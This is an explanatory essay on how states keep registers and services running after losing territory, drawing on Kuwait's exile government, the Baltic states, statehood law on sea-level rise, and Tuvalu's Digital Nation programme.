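# Running a state through digital and AI systems when its territory is lost

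## What a state must keep doing, and the ways it can lose its land

Digital continuity is a state's ability to keep its data and services working when its facilities at home fail or fall out of its control. Governments have long moved gold, archives and ministers out of an enemy's reach, but some states now keep their records of property ownership and citizenship only on computers, which can be in another country. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of low-lying islands, is putting its government services online because it may lose its land to the sea. Estonia keeps copies of core databases in Luxembourg in case a disaster destroys the originals. Ukraine moved data to foreign servers when Russia invaded in 2022. All three are counting on much of a state's work being able to continue without its territory. How much can continue depends on the type of work and how the state loses its land.

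### Three kinds of loss

Sea-level rise is the slowest of the threats to a state's land and the hardest to reverse. Tuvalu, Kiribati, the Maldives and the Marshall Islands also face stronger storms, damaged infrastructure and shortages of fresh water, so people may have to abandon an island before it goes under. The loss is very likely to be permanent, according to Eco-Business' *What will happen to the legal status of 'sinking' nations*, and the state loses its population as well as its territory. Whether what remains is still legally a state is unsettled. But there is time to prepare. Tuvalu is digitising while its people still live there, and Australia has already agreed by treaty to accept Tuvaluans who want to emigrate.

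Occupation by another state can come overnight. Kuwait's finance minister was still signing over control of state funds on 2 August 1990, the day Iraqi troops arrived. People caught up in an occupation also cannot tell how long it will last. Kuwait's lasted seven months, but six weeks in, an exiled oil executive told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Refugees Wait, and Hostages Return to US*, that he feared the world would lose interest and the occupation would come to be accepted. Nearly a third of Kuwaitis were abroad by then. The rest lived under a rival administration that claimed to do the same work as their own government, a problem that does not arise when a state loses its land to the sea.

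A state can also lose its computer systems while keeping its land. The OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world* lists natural disaster, a large cyberattack and power failure among the causes, and there may be no warning. The disruption lasts until engineers repair the damage or switch to another site. Meanwhile, the whole population is still in the country and needs to collect prescriptions and pay bills. Estonia experienced some of this in 2007, when cyberattacks led it to cut itself off from the outside internet. A small territory can make the problem worse. Monaco covers about three-quarters of a square mile, and its chief digital officer told Talmazan, in *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy*, that it has no room for a backup site several miles from the first.

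A government therefore has to prepare rather differently for each threat. If the sea is rising, it has years to copy its records, but the arrangement must then serve a scattered population permanently. If an army invades, the copies must already be out of the country, and somebody must be able to tell the government's entries from the occupier's. If a server room burns, the government mostly needs to recover quickly. An invader who also bombs data centres creates two of these problems at once.

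### Five kinds of work

Most of what a state does is keep authoritative records, establish who people are, make lawful decisions, collect and pay money, and physically enforce rules. Distance impairs some of these functions much more than others.

A copy of a population register is as useful in Luxembourg as in Tallinn, provided that somebody can read it and the courts accept it. But a register kept abroad goes out of date unless people in the lost territory can report births, deaths and house fires.

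The state needs those records to establish who people are. An office abroad can issue a passport to anyone it can match to an old entry, but the passport is useful only where border guards or bank clerks accept it. Government decisions also depend on acceptance by others. A cabinet can meet anywhere, while a parliament may need a quorum, but other governments and banks must continue to recognise the members of either body as entitled to decide.

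A state that has lost its territory can still pay people from abroad as long as it can access its funds and knows whom to pay. Collecting taxes is harder, because enforcement depends on someone who can seize property, and that person has to be where the property is. Income that arises abroad, such as investment returns, is less affected by the loss of territory.

Physical enforcement requires people on site. A government abroad can ask the courts and police of its host state (the country it operates from) to act there. At home, it can rely only on people who stayed and are willing to take risks for it. Hospitals, water and rubbish collection also need workers on site.

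### The machinery, and the sale of one house

A register is an official database whose entries have legal effect, unlike those in a telephone directory. You may lose your house, for example, because of a wrong entry in a land register. Registers run on servers, which are computers that answer requests from other computers. A data centre is a building full of servers, with its own power, cooling and network lines. The cloud is computing rented in somebody else's data centres and reached over a network. Its machines are always located in some country and subject to that country's police.

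Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. An owner who loses the key can't read the data either, however many copies survive. Keys also make digital signatures, which let anyone check who signed a file and whether it has changed since. A backup is a copy kept apart from the original so that staff can restore what a failure destroys. Staff must load it onto a working system before it can be used to answer requests. Its value depends on how recent it is, how far away it is kept, and whether anyone still has the keys, software and skill to restore it.

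Suppose somebody sells a house in a country that does all this digitally. The buyer and seller prove who they are with digital identities linked to the population register. If the seller is a company, the business register shows who may sign for it. The land register shows the present owner and any mortgage, and the cadastre, the official map of plots, shows the boundaries. The buyer's bank checks both before it lends, because the house is its security. The buyer and seller sign the contract with their digital keys, under property law that the state publishes in its official gazette. The bank sends the money, the tax office collects the tax, and an official changes the entry in the land register. In many countries ownership passes only at that point. If the seller then refuses to move out, the buyer needs a court to order the eviction and a bailiff to carry it out.

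The sale has affected the land, population and business registers, the cadastre and the gazette. The OECD page lists these five databases as examples of what Estonia set out to copy to Luxembourg.

If a state lost its land register and had no paper copy, house sales would stop because sellers could not prove ownership, even if identity records and bank balances were intact. Families could stay in their homes but could not borrow against them. A bank holding a mortgage could not show that it ranks ahead of other creditors, and a judge would have no entry to consult when two cousins claimed the same farm. Courts would have to re-establish ownership plot by plot from loan files, old contracts, tax bills and the word of neighbours. In Estonia, a printout of the register would not settle the matter under current law, because the register exists only digitally and, according to the OECD, has value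 as evidence only in that form. Parliament would first have to decide what else counts as proof.

If a state has a backup of its property register from the night before, it loses only one day's sales records. But if it runs one copy of the register at home and another abroad, and the connection between them breaks, each may accept a different buyer for the same house. Estonia's planners counted this among their hard technical problems, because they needed a way to prove a single version of the entries and their order after the connection had failed.

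An intact land register does not give the buyer of a house access to it. If the territory is occupied, the buyer has a claim to pursue later, but if the house is under the sea, the buyer may have only the basis for a claim.

### Kuwait's government in exile, 1990–91

Kuwait went through nearly all of this when there were computers but no web. The emir and his ministers formed a government in exile, one that claims to be a state's lawful authority while working from another country's territory. They lived and worked in a Sheraton hotel near Taif, a Saudi mountain town, and Time's *Toward A New Kuwait* describes an economic policy set there and carried out in London. Decision-making moved abroad easily, in part because there was no National Assembly to reassemble there. It had already been dissolved, as Human Rights Watch noted in its account of the months before the invasion.

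Convincing outsiders took more effort. The finance minister's letter of 2 August gave managers outside Kuwait control of the central bank, the state oil company, the Kuwait Investment Authority and other public bodies. Lawyers for the fund managers soon questioned it because it had not been properly witnessed and the handwriting of the date looked inconsistent, according to an official's minute in the FCO's *Hong Kong* (1990), a British Foreign Office file. The official knew of no practical obstacle in Britain or its dependent territories, but he asked the Kuwaiti embassy for something more formal. A digital signature with a trusted time stamp could settle who signed such a letter and when, but not whether the signer still had authority to act for Kuwait.

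The government could pay because it already had an estimated $100 billion abroad. Foreign governments froze Kuwaiti assets at once, which kept them from Iraq, according to a UN mission's damage report that Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar sent to the Security Council (*Lettre datée du 26 avril 1991*, 1991). Gold kept in Kuwait had no such protection. The central bank held roughly half of its approximately 2.5 million ounces in its own vaults, and the mission learned that 1.3 million ounces had gone. The freeze also kept Kuwaitis from using their own accounts. Britain imposed it on the day of the invasion and released the accounts of individuals living outside Kuwait and Iraq only in November, according to MEES's *Bank of England Frees Accounts of Kuwaiti Individuals* (1990).

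In early September the exile government's radio station announced allowances for the estimated 150,000 Kuwaitis in Saudi Arabia. The Associated Press gave the rates in a report printed on the same newspaper page as Jensen (1990), *82nd Airborne GIs tired of the waiting game*. The head of a family would get $320 a month, other members over 21 would get $160 and younger members $80, with $400 for housing for a family of up to five and a one-time payment of $1,330. A couple with two children would receive $1,040 a month. Rates elsewhere in the Gulf followed the local cost of living, and in Britain, by Time's figures, a family of four averaged more than $3,000. In mid-September MEES, in *Kuwaiti Government Plans Financial Support for Exiles* (1990), still expected the details of the scheme "soon".

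Other Gulf countries helped support Kuwaitis abroad. MEES's *Central Bank of Kuwait Arranges Support for Kuwaitis Stranded Abroad* (1990) reported that Gulf banks exchanged Kuwaiti dinars at pre-invasion rates for Kuwaiti passport holders, while Kuwait's central bank worked out how much of the losses it would cover. The United Arab Emirates gave refugees free housing, schooling and health care. Kuwait had almost no oil income, so it drew on its sovereign wealth fund to meet its own costs, which a poorer state could not have done. Al Majalla's *How Iraq's invasion of Kuwait dealt a lasting economic blow* puts the withdrawals at about $17 billion, including the cost of the liberation itself.

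Someone had smuggled 25 computer discs out of Kuwait, covering all 1.75 million registered residents, with their addresses, fingerprints and identifying marks. Kuwait's UN ambassador described the discs in The Christian Science Monitor's *Kuwait Seeks Protection of Records* (1990) and asked the UN to safeguard the data, since Iraq was resettling the population and destroying records and identity cards. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 677 (1990)* condemned the destruction and told the Secretary-General to take custody of a copy of the population register, certified by Kuwait's government and complete up to 1 August. The cut-off date was also important because it excluded anything the occupier might enter afterwards.

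A population register was still useful long after the war. In 2004 and 2005 the United Nations Compensation Commission had to decide which of Kuwait's bedoun, long-settled residents who mostly had no nationality, had lived there in August 1990 and so might receive $2,500 each (*Report and Recommendations of the "D1" Panel of Commissioners*, 2005). Officials began with a Kuwaiti civil database of 176,968 bedoun, which may or may not have come from the smuggled discs, and provisionally passed 38,296 applicants. Another 959 were in neither that database nor the interior ministry's, and had to produce other papers before officials would interview them.

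Most other files were not saved. The UN mission of 1991 found most archives and equipment in public buildings destroyed or looted. Shops had lost their written records of what customers had bought on credit. The national museum's full inventory had burned, so the government could give UNESCO only a partial list of the stolen objects to circulate. The Los Angeles Times' *Aftermath of War* reported that many of the 400,000 Kuwaitis who had fled to other Gulf states had no passports or identity documents because Iraqi troops had seized them, and that the government planned special cards to get them home.

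Inside Kuwait, the exile government could act only through people who had stayed. *The Kuwaiti Resistance* (Levins 1995), by an accountant who lived through the occupation, describes how Kuwaitis boycotted work, except for essential staff and those who went in to back up computer data. Oil managers used a satellite telephone to ask the government in Taif for permission to work beside the Iraqis, so that nobody would later call them collaborators. Couriers brought in government cash. But Iraq set the rules that soldiers could enforce. It made its own dinar the only legal money and fixed the exchange rate at one to one, though a Kuwaiti dinar had fetched ten or twelve Iraqi dinars on the open market in July. When the refuse service collapsed, with most of its trucks stolen and its foreign workers gone, businessmen and civil servants drove the remaining trucks.

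## Whether a state without territory is still a state in law

Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council declared that the annexation had no legal validity. Kuwait remained a state in law, although its government worked from a hotel and controlled none of its land. The case was easy because the land still existed and most of the world wanted Iraq to leave. No state has yet lost all its land to the sea. If one does, the legal force of its passports, registers and fishing licences will depend on whether other governments still recognise it as a state.

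### Making a state and keeping one

The usual definition of a state comes from the Montevideo Convention, which governments of the Americas signed in 1933. Its first article lists four things a state should have: a defined territory, a population that lives there permanently, a government, and the ability to conduct relations with other states. Lawyers elsewhere use the same four criteria. There is no minimum size, and Tuvalu qualifies with about 26 square kilometres of land. But territory has generally meant natural land. In 1978 a court in Cologne ruled that Sealand, a wartime gun platform in the North Sea whose occupier had declared it a principality, was not a state, partly because it was not natural land.

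The criteria work better for deciding whether a new state exists than whether an old one has ended. A breakaway region has to show that it meets them before other governments will treat it as a state. But an established state can fail one of them for years and keep its seat at the UN, as Somalia did after 1991, when no government controlled the country. Lawyers call this state continuity, the principle that a state survives changes in its territory, population or government.

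The argument for applying the principle to a drowned island goes roughly like this:

1. The Montevideo criteria identify a new state. They include no rule about when an existing one ends.
2. Other states presume that an existing state continues, even if it loses its government or control of its land.
3. That presumption has held for decades at a time, most clearly for the Baltic states under Soviet rule.
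4. If flooding ended a state, its people could lose their nationality and their fishing grounds without having agreed to it.
5. A state that loses its land to the sea should therefore remain a state until its own people decide otherwise.

Few lawyers would dispute the presumption, but lawyers disagree about whether it would still apply if a state permanently lost all its land. The Baltic history is the best available test.

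### The Baltic states, 1940–91

The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940 and annexed them that August. The United States never recognised the annexation. Baltic diplomats kept their accreditation in Washington, supported partly by Baltic assets that the United States had frozen, and Estonia's consulate in New York went on issuing passports. Sweden, by contrast, accepted the annexation and handed Moscow the Baltic gold it was holding. Britain withheld formal recognition, but in the late 1960s it used Baltic gold held in London to settle British claims against the Soviet Union.

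When Soviet rule collapsed in 1991, most Western governments treated the three Baltic countries as old states that had recovered their independence. Because the Estonian state had never ceased to exist in law, it accepted as citizens the people who had been citizens in June 1940, along with their descendants. It also used pre-war records, by then half a century old, to return nationalised farms and houses.

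The Baltic states went 51 years without controlling any of their land, which is strong evidence that a state can survive the loss of effective government. It is weaker evidence that a state can survive losing its land to the sea. Estonia's land still existed, most Estonians still lived there, and continued recognition kept open their claim to get it back. Governments also had a specific legal reason to reject the annexation, because international law does not let a state acquire territory by illegal force, but no equivalent rule requires them to disregard the loss of land to flooding.

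An island state could reply that it too is the victim of a wrong, committed by the countries whose emissions raised the sea. The main documents in favour of continuity do not rely on this argument. The UN's International Law Commission excluded causation and responsibility from its study of sea-level rise from the start. The General Assembly's 2026 declaration leaves out the human cause of the rise, as Matthias Nouvet points out in *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

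Continuity is easier in one respect for a state that loses its land to the sea than for one that is annexed, because a rival government is unlikely to take its place. The Soviet Union claimed to be the lawful authority in Tallinn and had an army there, so a government that went on dealing with Estonian diplomats risked annoying a superpower. Continuing to treat Tuvalu as a state would cause most foreign ministries very little trouble, and I suspect this will matter more in practice than the missing land.

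In the Alliance of Small Island States' *Explanation of Vote on the GA Resolution on the Advisory Opinion* (2026), Belize's ambassador told the General Assembly that no state has involuntarily ceased to exist since the UN was founded. Yugoslavia is a difficult case for this claim. Serbia and Montenegro insisted in 1992 that they were continuing the old federation, but the Security Council considered that the federation had ceased to exist, and the General Assembly told them to apply for UN membership afresh. Still, successor states took over all of Yugoslavia's land and people. A state lost to the sea would have no successor, so ending its statehood would leave nobody responsible for its citizens or debts.

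### What the Commission and the Court concluded

The International Law Commission is a UN body of 34 legal experts who study international law and help to write it down. Its study group on sea-level rise was asked to map the legal questions without proposing changes to existing law. The group's *Final report of the Study Group on sea-level rise* (2025) found "strong support among States" for the view that affected states keep their statehood, sovereignty and membership of international organisations. It noted that the Montevideo criteria do not address continuity in the face of rising seas. It based continuity on a state's right to preserve its existence and territorial integrity, and on self-determination, a people's right to choose its own political status. On this view, a population cannot lose its state without consenting.

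Some of these conclusions describe what governments favour, and others read like statements of existing law. Britain had objected to this ambiguity. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Concluding the Normative Synergy on State Continuity*, it told the Commission to separate existing law from possible future law, and not to read too much into other states' silence. One of the post's authors had assisted the study group's co-chair on statehood, but the post still concludes that states have backed the survival of island states without agreeing on the legal means of securing it.

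The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, addressed this question in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions carry great authority but do not bind states. Several participants had argued for a strong presumption that a state continues to exist even after it loses all its territory and its population is displaced. The Court recorded the argument and replied in one sentence, without giving reasons, that if an established state loses one of its constituent elements, this "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood".

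The Court's phrase "not necessarily" leaves open that statehood might sometimes be lost. The Court also referred to the loss of *one* element of statehood. A state whose islands flood and whose people move abroad has lost its territory and arguably its permanent population, and its government has nowhere left to enforce its laws. The participants had described that combined loss, but the Court's sentence does not clearly cover it.

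Lawyers have read the sentence very differently. Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, sets out a modest reading, in which the Court only restated that statehood is hard to lose, and a far-reaching one, in which a state can exist without territory or population. A commentary from Columbia Law School reads the sentence as a sign of general agreement with the Commission. Galvão Teles, who co-chaired the Commission's study group, and Comar go further and write that the Court unanimously declined to apply the Montevideo criteria point for point to continuity. That is a lot to infer from a sentence that does not mention Montevideo.

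Judge Peter Tomka, however, suggested in a separate declaration, quoted by Galvão Teles and Comar, that the disappearance of a state's land "would tend to result in the demise" of the state. He also doubted that a new rule of customary law had formed. A rule of customary law binds states because they consistently follow it and believe that the law requires them to. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts*, states would first have to take "a firm and public position" for anyone who shares Tomka's view.

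### What the General Assembly did in 2026

Governments took a position on this question twice in 2026. On 20 May the UN General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the International Court of Justice's climate opinion. The resolution "affirms the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise", without the Court's qualifier "not necessarily". But it covered the whole opinion, including states' duties over emissions, so the vote does not measure support for this one point. Britain voted in favour and then explained that the resolution was meant to reflect the Court's opinion, not to develop or interpret it.

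The Assembly also adopted a declaration on sea-level rise that affirms a "presumption in favour of continued statehood", including UN membership (Anderson, 2026, *World Leaders Approve First UN Declaration On Sea Level Rise*). Australia and Cabo Verde led the negotiations, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN talks. World leaders approved the text on 24 September 2026. The United States did not block it, and the Assembly formally endorsed it without a vote on 12 October.

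The declaration is not legally binding and brings no new money. Nouvet notes in his EJIL: Talk! post that it does not state a ground for the presumption. That could cause trouble later, because evidence can rebut a presumption, and without a stated ground it is hard to know what evidence would be enough. Fifty years without a resident might be enough, or an unelected cabinet. The declaration also only encourages co-operation over sea-level rise, which the Court's opinion called a legal obligation.

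Even so, the declaration largely provides the public position that Tomka found missing. A government that later wanted to treat Tuvalu as extinct would have to explain why it had not objected to the declaration.

### Tuvalu's constitution and other countries' promises

Tuvalu addressed the question in its 2023 constitution without waiting for the UN. Under section 2, the state "shall remain in perpetuity" whatever physical territory it loses to climate change or other causes, and its boundaries, including those at sea, are permanent.

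Section 2 of Tuvalu's constitution binds the country's own judges and officials, so a future cabinet could not treat the state as dissolved on the grounds that the last atoll had become uninhabitable. But it creates no duty for other states. States are equal in law, so none can legislate for another, and even a treaty binds only those that agree to it. If constitutions bound outsiders, a country could annex its neighbour by amending its own. Russia wrote four Ukrainian regions into its constitution in 2022, and 143 states voted in the UN General Assembly to reject the annexation. For other governments, section 2 is evidence of what Tuvalu claims, and it can contribute to customary law only if they accept that claim.

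Tuvalu has therefore been obtaining promises from other countries to keep recognising it as a state. The firmest is in the Falepili Union treaty, signed with Australia in November 2023, which also gives Australia a say in Tuvalu's security arrangements. In a clause quoted by Galvão Teles and Comar, the two countries recognise that "the statehood and sovereignty of Tuvalu will continue" despite sea-level rise, together with the rights and duties that go with them. This binds Australia, where many Tuvaluans are likely to live, but no other country.

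The leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum, whose 18 members include Australia and New Zealand, have made two relevant declarations. In the 2021 *Declaration on Preserving Maritime Zones*, they said they intended to maintain their maritime zones once they had notified the UN of them. In 2023 they applied the presumption of continued statehood to sea-level rise without qualification, according to the EJIL: Talk! post on state continuity. Both declarations are political commitments, but they are also evidence of what states in the region believe the law to be.

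Tuvalu has also sought joint communiqués with individual countries. Its foreign ministry has asked governments that open diplomatic relations with it to accept that its statehood is permanent and that its existing maritime boundaries will stand regardless of sea-level rise. Such a communiqué is usually a statement of policy, but it can bind the two governments if its wording shows that they intended to be bound.

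In its communiqués, Tuvalu has asked for recognition of permanent statehood and fixed boundaries, not of digital statehood. The Falepili clause also concerns statehood and sovereignty, and does not mention servers or an online government. Some press reports claim that 26 countries have recognised Tuvalu's "digital statehood", an understandable confusion because Tuvalu launched its digital plans and its diplomatic campaign as parts of the same project. The count of 26 is not good evidence that any country has agreed to accept a digital state in place of a physical one.

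Tuvalu is better off with what it asked for, which is for other countries to accept its statehood as permanent. If they recognised it only as a digital state, a long failure of its computer systems might put its status in doubt. A country that accepts its statehood as permanent has agreed to keep treating it as a state even if those systems fail. Whatever the 26 countries signed, far more have now accepted a UN declaration that passed without a vote.

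### The sea around the islands, and what it earns

Most of an atoll state's territory is water. According to Anderson, Kiribati's territory spans 3.5 million square kilometres of ocean, and only 0.02% of it is land. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state measures its maritime zones outwards from a baseline, normally the low-water line along its coast. Its territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the baseline, and its exclusive economic zone, where it controls fishing and other resources, up to 200.

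A tiny island with no neighbours within 400 nautical miles can generate an exclusive economic zone of about 431,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Sweden. If it is legally only a rock, unable to sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own, it generates just a territorial sea of about 1,550 square kilometres. The loss of an island's fresh water could therefore threaten a state's income well before the island disappears.

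The traditional view is that baselines move with the coast. Vidas and Freestone (2022), in *The Impacts of Sea Level Rise and the Law of the Sea*, explain that this interpretation developed when coastlines and sea levels changed little. If it still applied, a retreating shore would move the outer limits inwards, and foreign fleets could fish without a licence in waters that had belonged to the island state.

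Island states argue that the limits of their maritime zones stay fixed. In their view, once a state has published its coordinates and deposited them with the UN Secretary-General, it has no duty to revise them when the coast retreats. The International Court of Justice agreed that the convention does not require its parties to update the coordinates. The International Law Commission found nothing to prevent a state from keeping them, and added that a neighbour could not use the changed coastline to escape an agreed maritime boundary. The General Assembly went further in the 2026 declaration and affirmed that states can maintain their zones. The 56 Commonwealth countries had already said the same in October 2024, according to The Star's *Commonwealth leaders say sinking nations should keep their maritime boundaries* (2024).

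State practice is consistent with this, as AOSIS knows of no state that has filed new baselines because it lost land. The law on maritime zones is therefore more settled than the law on statehood, which the Court addressed in one sentence without giving reasons. But the Court's finding on zones was about charts and coordinates, and it did not directly answer participants' argument that a completely submerged state should keep its zones. The zones also need an owner. If Tuvalu stopped being a state, its coordinates would still be on file in New York, but it is not clear who could sell the fishing rights.

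Those rights are a major source of government revenue in Tuvalu. Tuvalu belongs to a group of eight Pacific countries that sell foreign tuna fleets the right to fish in their waters by the day, at a minimum price of $8,000 a day for a large net-fishing vessel. Like the investments that supported Kuwait's exiles, this income does not depend on taxing people at home, and officials could manage the sales from an office abroad. They would still need patrol boats, their own or someone else's, to deal with ships that did not pay.

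### A nation without land

In *The Nation Ex-Situ* (2011), the legal scholar Maxine Burkett proposed a way to organise such a state. "Ex situ" is Latin for "off site", and conservationists use it for species kept alive outside their natural habitat. The state would keep its sovereignty permanently while its citizens lived in other countries. Its government would act as a kind of trustee, managing the state's resources for its people and representing them wherever they had settled. Burkett drew on the UN trusteeship system, under which countries administered former colonies and other territories on behalf of their inhabitants.

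The Holy See and the Order of Malta are partial precedents. The Holy See had no territory between 1870 and 1929, but it continued to exchange diplomats and sign treaties. The Order of Malta, a Catholic order that lost Malta in 1798, has diplomatic relations with more than 100 states and issues passports from its headquarters in Rome. However, most lawyers do not regard the order as a state, and it is only an observer at the UN. A similar status would let Tuvalu keep its diplomats but might not let it keep its fishing zone, because the law of the sea gives such zones to coastal states.

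*State continuity, self-determination and sea-level rise* (2025) describes the most basic objection, that statehood requires land and a state therefore loses its status when it is completely submerged. Even if the state survives, its population must live somewhere and its government must have a territorial seat, as Theodor Schilling, a legal scholar who supports continuity, observed in a comment on the EJIL: Talk! post. That place will normally be in another state. A Tuvaluan government in Brisbane could keep a list of its citizens there, but Australian police would enforce Australian law among them, and Tuvalu could collect a tax from them only if they chose to pay or Australia helped.

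Buying land abroad does not give a state new territory. Kiribati bought about 20 square kilometres of land in Fiji in 2014, but that land is still subject to Fijian law. It would become Kiribati's territory only if Fiji ceded sovereignty over it, which few governments would do willingly.

The state's claim to its waters may also become harder to defend over time. The first generation abroad will remember the islands, but their great-grandchildren may have only an Australian passport and a share of the fishing revenue. Other countries could then ask why a scattered group of heirs should control hundreds of thousands of square kilometres of ocean. Supporters can answer that the resources belonged to a people who did little to cause the flood, and who did not agree to give them up by moving away under pressure. That answer seems strong for the people who had to leave. Its strength a century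 later depends partly on whether their descendants still act together as a political community.

### What an online government can prove

A working online government could help to show that a state without territory still has a functioning legal order. If Tuvaluans in three countries voted in the same election, registered their children's births with the same office and took disputes over fishing revenue to the same court, a foreign ministry could cite this as evidence when deciding who speaks for Tuvalu. Such evidence would be especially useful if two groups of exiles each claimed to be the cabinet.

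This evidence has limited legal value, though. An established state does not need a working administration to survive. Somalia remained a state without an effective government, and Estonia remained one while Soviet officials ran the country. A working administration is also not enough to create a state. Asgardia, a project founded in 2016, has a constitution and an online parliament, and in 2017 it put a small satellite carrying its members' data into orbit, but no UN member recognises it. Tuvalu has an advantage over Asgardia because it was already a state before it went online.

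An online system can help a state meet the Montevideo criteria of government and perhaps the capacity to conduct foreign relations, but it cannot supply territory. An agreement with the host state protects a data embassy, but the embassy still stands on the host's land. A population register can identify 10,000 citizens without making them a community living in one place. The system also runs on equipment in another jurisdiction, so its independence depends on the host and the provider not interfering with it. It cannot make other countries accept the passports it issues.

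## Tuvalu's Digital Nation programme

Tuvalu's digital plans grew out of its campaign to have other countries promise to recognise it permanently as a state. Simon Kofe, then foreign minister, told Tabureguci in *Tuvalu races against time and tide in “Future Now” project* that the country's 2020 foreign policy, Te Sikulagi, had made such a promise a condition of new diplomatic ties. Even with these promises, Tuvalu would still need a way to provide services such as issuing birth certificates after its offices had flooded. Kofe's ministry launched the Future Now Project (Te Ataeao Nei in Tuvaluan) on 27 October 2021 to address both recognition and administration.

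Kofe described three initiatives in Devpolicy Blog's *Tuvalu's Future Now Project* (2021). Tuvalu would base its diplomacy on its own values, such as *kaitasi* (shared responsibility), seek permanent recognition of its statehood and its waters, and build a digital nation. The digital nation would include an administrative system that the government could move to another location, and digital copies of historical documents and cultural records. By April 2022, climate advocacy had become a fourth initiative, according to Islands Business (2022). Kofe told Tabureguci that Tuvalu would rely fully on the project only if its other climate strategies failed.

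He did not mention a digital model of the islands in 2021. That arrived a year later, with the publicity.

### The launch campaign

In November 2022, at the COP27 climate conference in Egypt, Kofe appeared in a video on what looked like a Tuvaluan beach. The camera then pulled back to show that the beach was computer-generated. The consulting company Accenture built this pilot, a model of Te Afualiku, the country's smallest islet. *Digital Tuvalu* (Rothe, Boas and colleagues, 2024) explains that the islet was modelled first because the sea threatens it first.

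The Monkeys, an advertising agency that worked on the launch, puts the video's reach at 2.1 billion people, about a quarter of humanity. In advertising, reach usually means the combined audience of every outlet that carried a story, so many fewer people will have watched the video. The agency also lists COP27's approval of a climate damage fund among the results that followed the launch. Small island states had been asking for such a fund since the early 1990s, and the agency offers no evidence that the video influenced the decision. Its claim that ten nations had recognised Tuvalu's "digital sovereignty" repeats the confusion of digital sovereignty with permanent statehood.

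The campaign presented the digital replica on its website, Tuvalu.tv, as "a new 'defined territory'" that would help Tuvalu stay sovereign. Under the law on statehood, a computer model does not count as territory or help a state stay sovereign.

Kofe gave a progress report at the next climate conference, in December 2023. Tuvalu had finished a 3D scan of its islands, begun work on submarine cables and a cultural archive, and started exploring a digital identity system. He had stepped down as foreign minister that July but remained the project's spokesman. He later returned to the cabinet as minister for transport, energy, communication and innovation, and his ministry employs the project's staff.

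The staff's work has been much quieter than the launch. They held consultations in Funafuti, the capital, in November 2025, three years after the video, and in May 2026 they were partway through a round of meetings on the outer islands. Colette Mortreux, a climate adaptation researcher at the University of Melbourne, wrote in East Asia Forum that some people in Tuvalu had not heard of the project in early 2023. Promotion abroad has continued, and in April 2026 Tuvalu's UN ambassador presented the Digital Nation on a conference panel in Dallas. The United Nations' *Digital Sovereignty and the Future of Nationhood* (2026) describes the event as covering blockchain and other "innovative systems".

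### The Digital Ark

The Digital Ark is a cloud platform for scans and stories of Tuvaluan objects, values and practices. Residents choose what goes in. Venu Edwin Pedro and Jess Marinaccio, who work on the project, wrote in Devpolicy Blog's *Hope in Tuvalu's climate change response* (2026) that they had interviewed about 30 people by February 2026. One woman wanted to preserve coconut trees and the things people make from them, because they link Tuvaluans to their ancestors. A young person chose weaving *pulou*, local hats. Other residents suggested canoe making and the ball for a traditional sport, according to Global Voices' *Tuvalu aims to become a 'Digital Nation' amid rising sea levels* (2026), and one workshop produced 3D scans of hats and pillows.

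Early descriptions of the project were far more ambitious than later ones. In February 2023, Mortreux wrote that it was already digitising records of birds, fish, songs, recipes and even the national volleyball team's scores. In *The Tuvalu Vaka Cable* (Devpolicy Blog, December 2025), Kofe and two colleagues reported success only "on a small scale", with digital stories about historically important objects that nobody had documented before.

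A 3D scan of a hat records its shape and pattern, but not which leaves to pick, how to prepare them or where to start weaving. A long video of a weaver at work would preserve more. A recording can help people learn, but it can't ensure that anyone does, and the young person's worry was that too few people in Tuvalu still use this knowledge.

It is not settled who will hold this material. The project team told Global Voices in May 2026 that Tuvalu must host the platforms and keep sovereignty over them, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the material safe. Tuvalu would control a server in Funafuti, but the same storm could destroy both the server and the objects it documents. A server in Sydney would be safe from that storm but subject to Australian law. Storing encrypted copies abroad would ease the problem if Tuvalu held the keys and kept them safe.

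The team has also learned that some contributors want only their family or island community to see what they share, so the Ark needs several levels of access. Di Fonzo (2025) interviewed officials, academics and campaigners for her thesis, *Small Island Digital States*, and intellectual property was one of the main themes. If a company abroad copied a woven pattern from the archive and sold it, the family that contributed it might have no practical remedy.

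### The digital twin

A digital twin is a detailed model of a real place, updated from measurements. Engineers began taking these measurements in Tuvalu well before the digital nation was announced. In 2019, a coastal protection project under the UN Development Programme (UNDP) worked with the mapping company Fugro to survey all the islands and the shallow seabed with lidar, which calculates height by timing the reflections of laser pulses fired from an aircraft. The project's chief technical adviser called Tuvalu the first atoll nation to have all its islands fully surveyed this way, according to UNDP's *How Tuvalu has challenged climate threats* (2025). The country's average elevation is 1.83 metres, so differences of a few centimetres can determine which houses flood.

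In May 2019 the coastal project also gave Tuvalu's lands and survey department a drone and two computers with software to process lidar data, and a second drone followed (UNDP, 2020). The department can therefore update parts of the map without hiring an aircraft.

In a December 2023 message, Kofe announced that a scan of 124 islands and islets was complete. *Tuvalu preserves history online as rising seas threaten existence* (The Star, 2024) described the scan as the basis for a digital clone, and Tuvalu.tv lists it among the achievements since the 2022 launch. It is unclear whether the scan was a new survey or a reworking of the 2019 data. Either way, the coastal project had already mapped every island, so the campaign probably deserves less of the credit than its website suggests.

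The twin is currently most useful for monitoring changes in the landscape. Mortreux and Aselu (2026), in *Tuvalu's Digital Nation*, point to project videos in which staff use GPS and drones to track these changes so that the government can decide where to spend money on adaptation. If two surveys of the same beach show that it has lost half a metre of sand, engineers know where to look first. The surveys have to continue, because without new measurements the twin would become a historical record of one year's coastline.

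A dated survey might also help with land disputes. Erosion and shifting boundaries are causing more of them, according to International IDEA's *Tuvalu*, a study of climate change and democracy in the country. The survey could show where a boundary ran before the shore moved, if somebody had first matched the plots to coordinates. To decide which family had the right to a plot, a judge would still need the land records and a knowledge of the island's customs.

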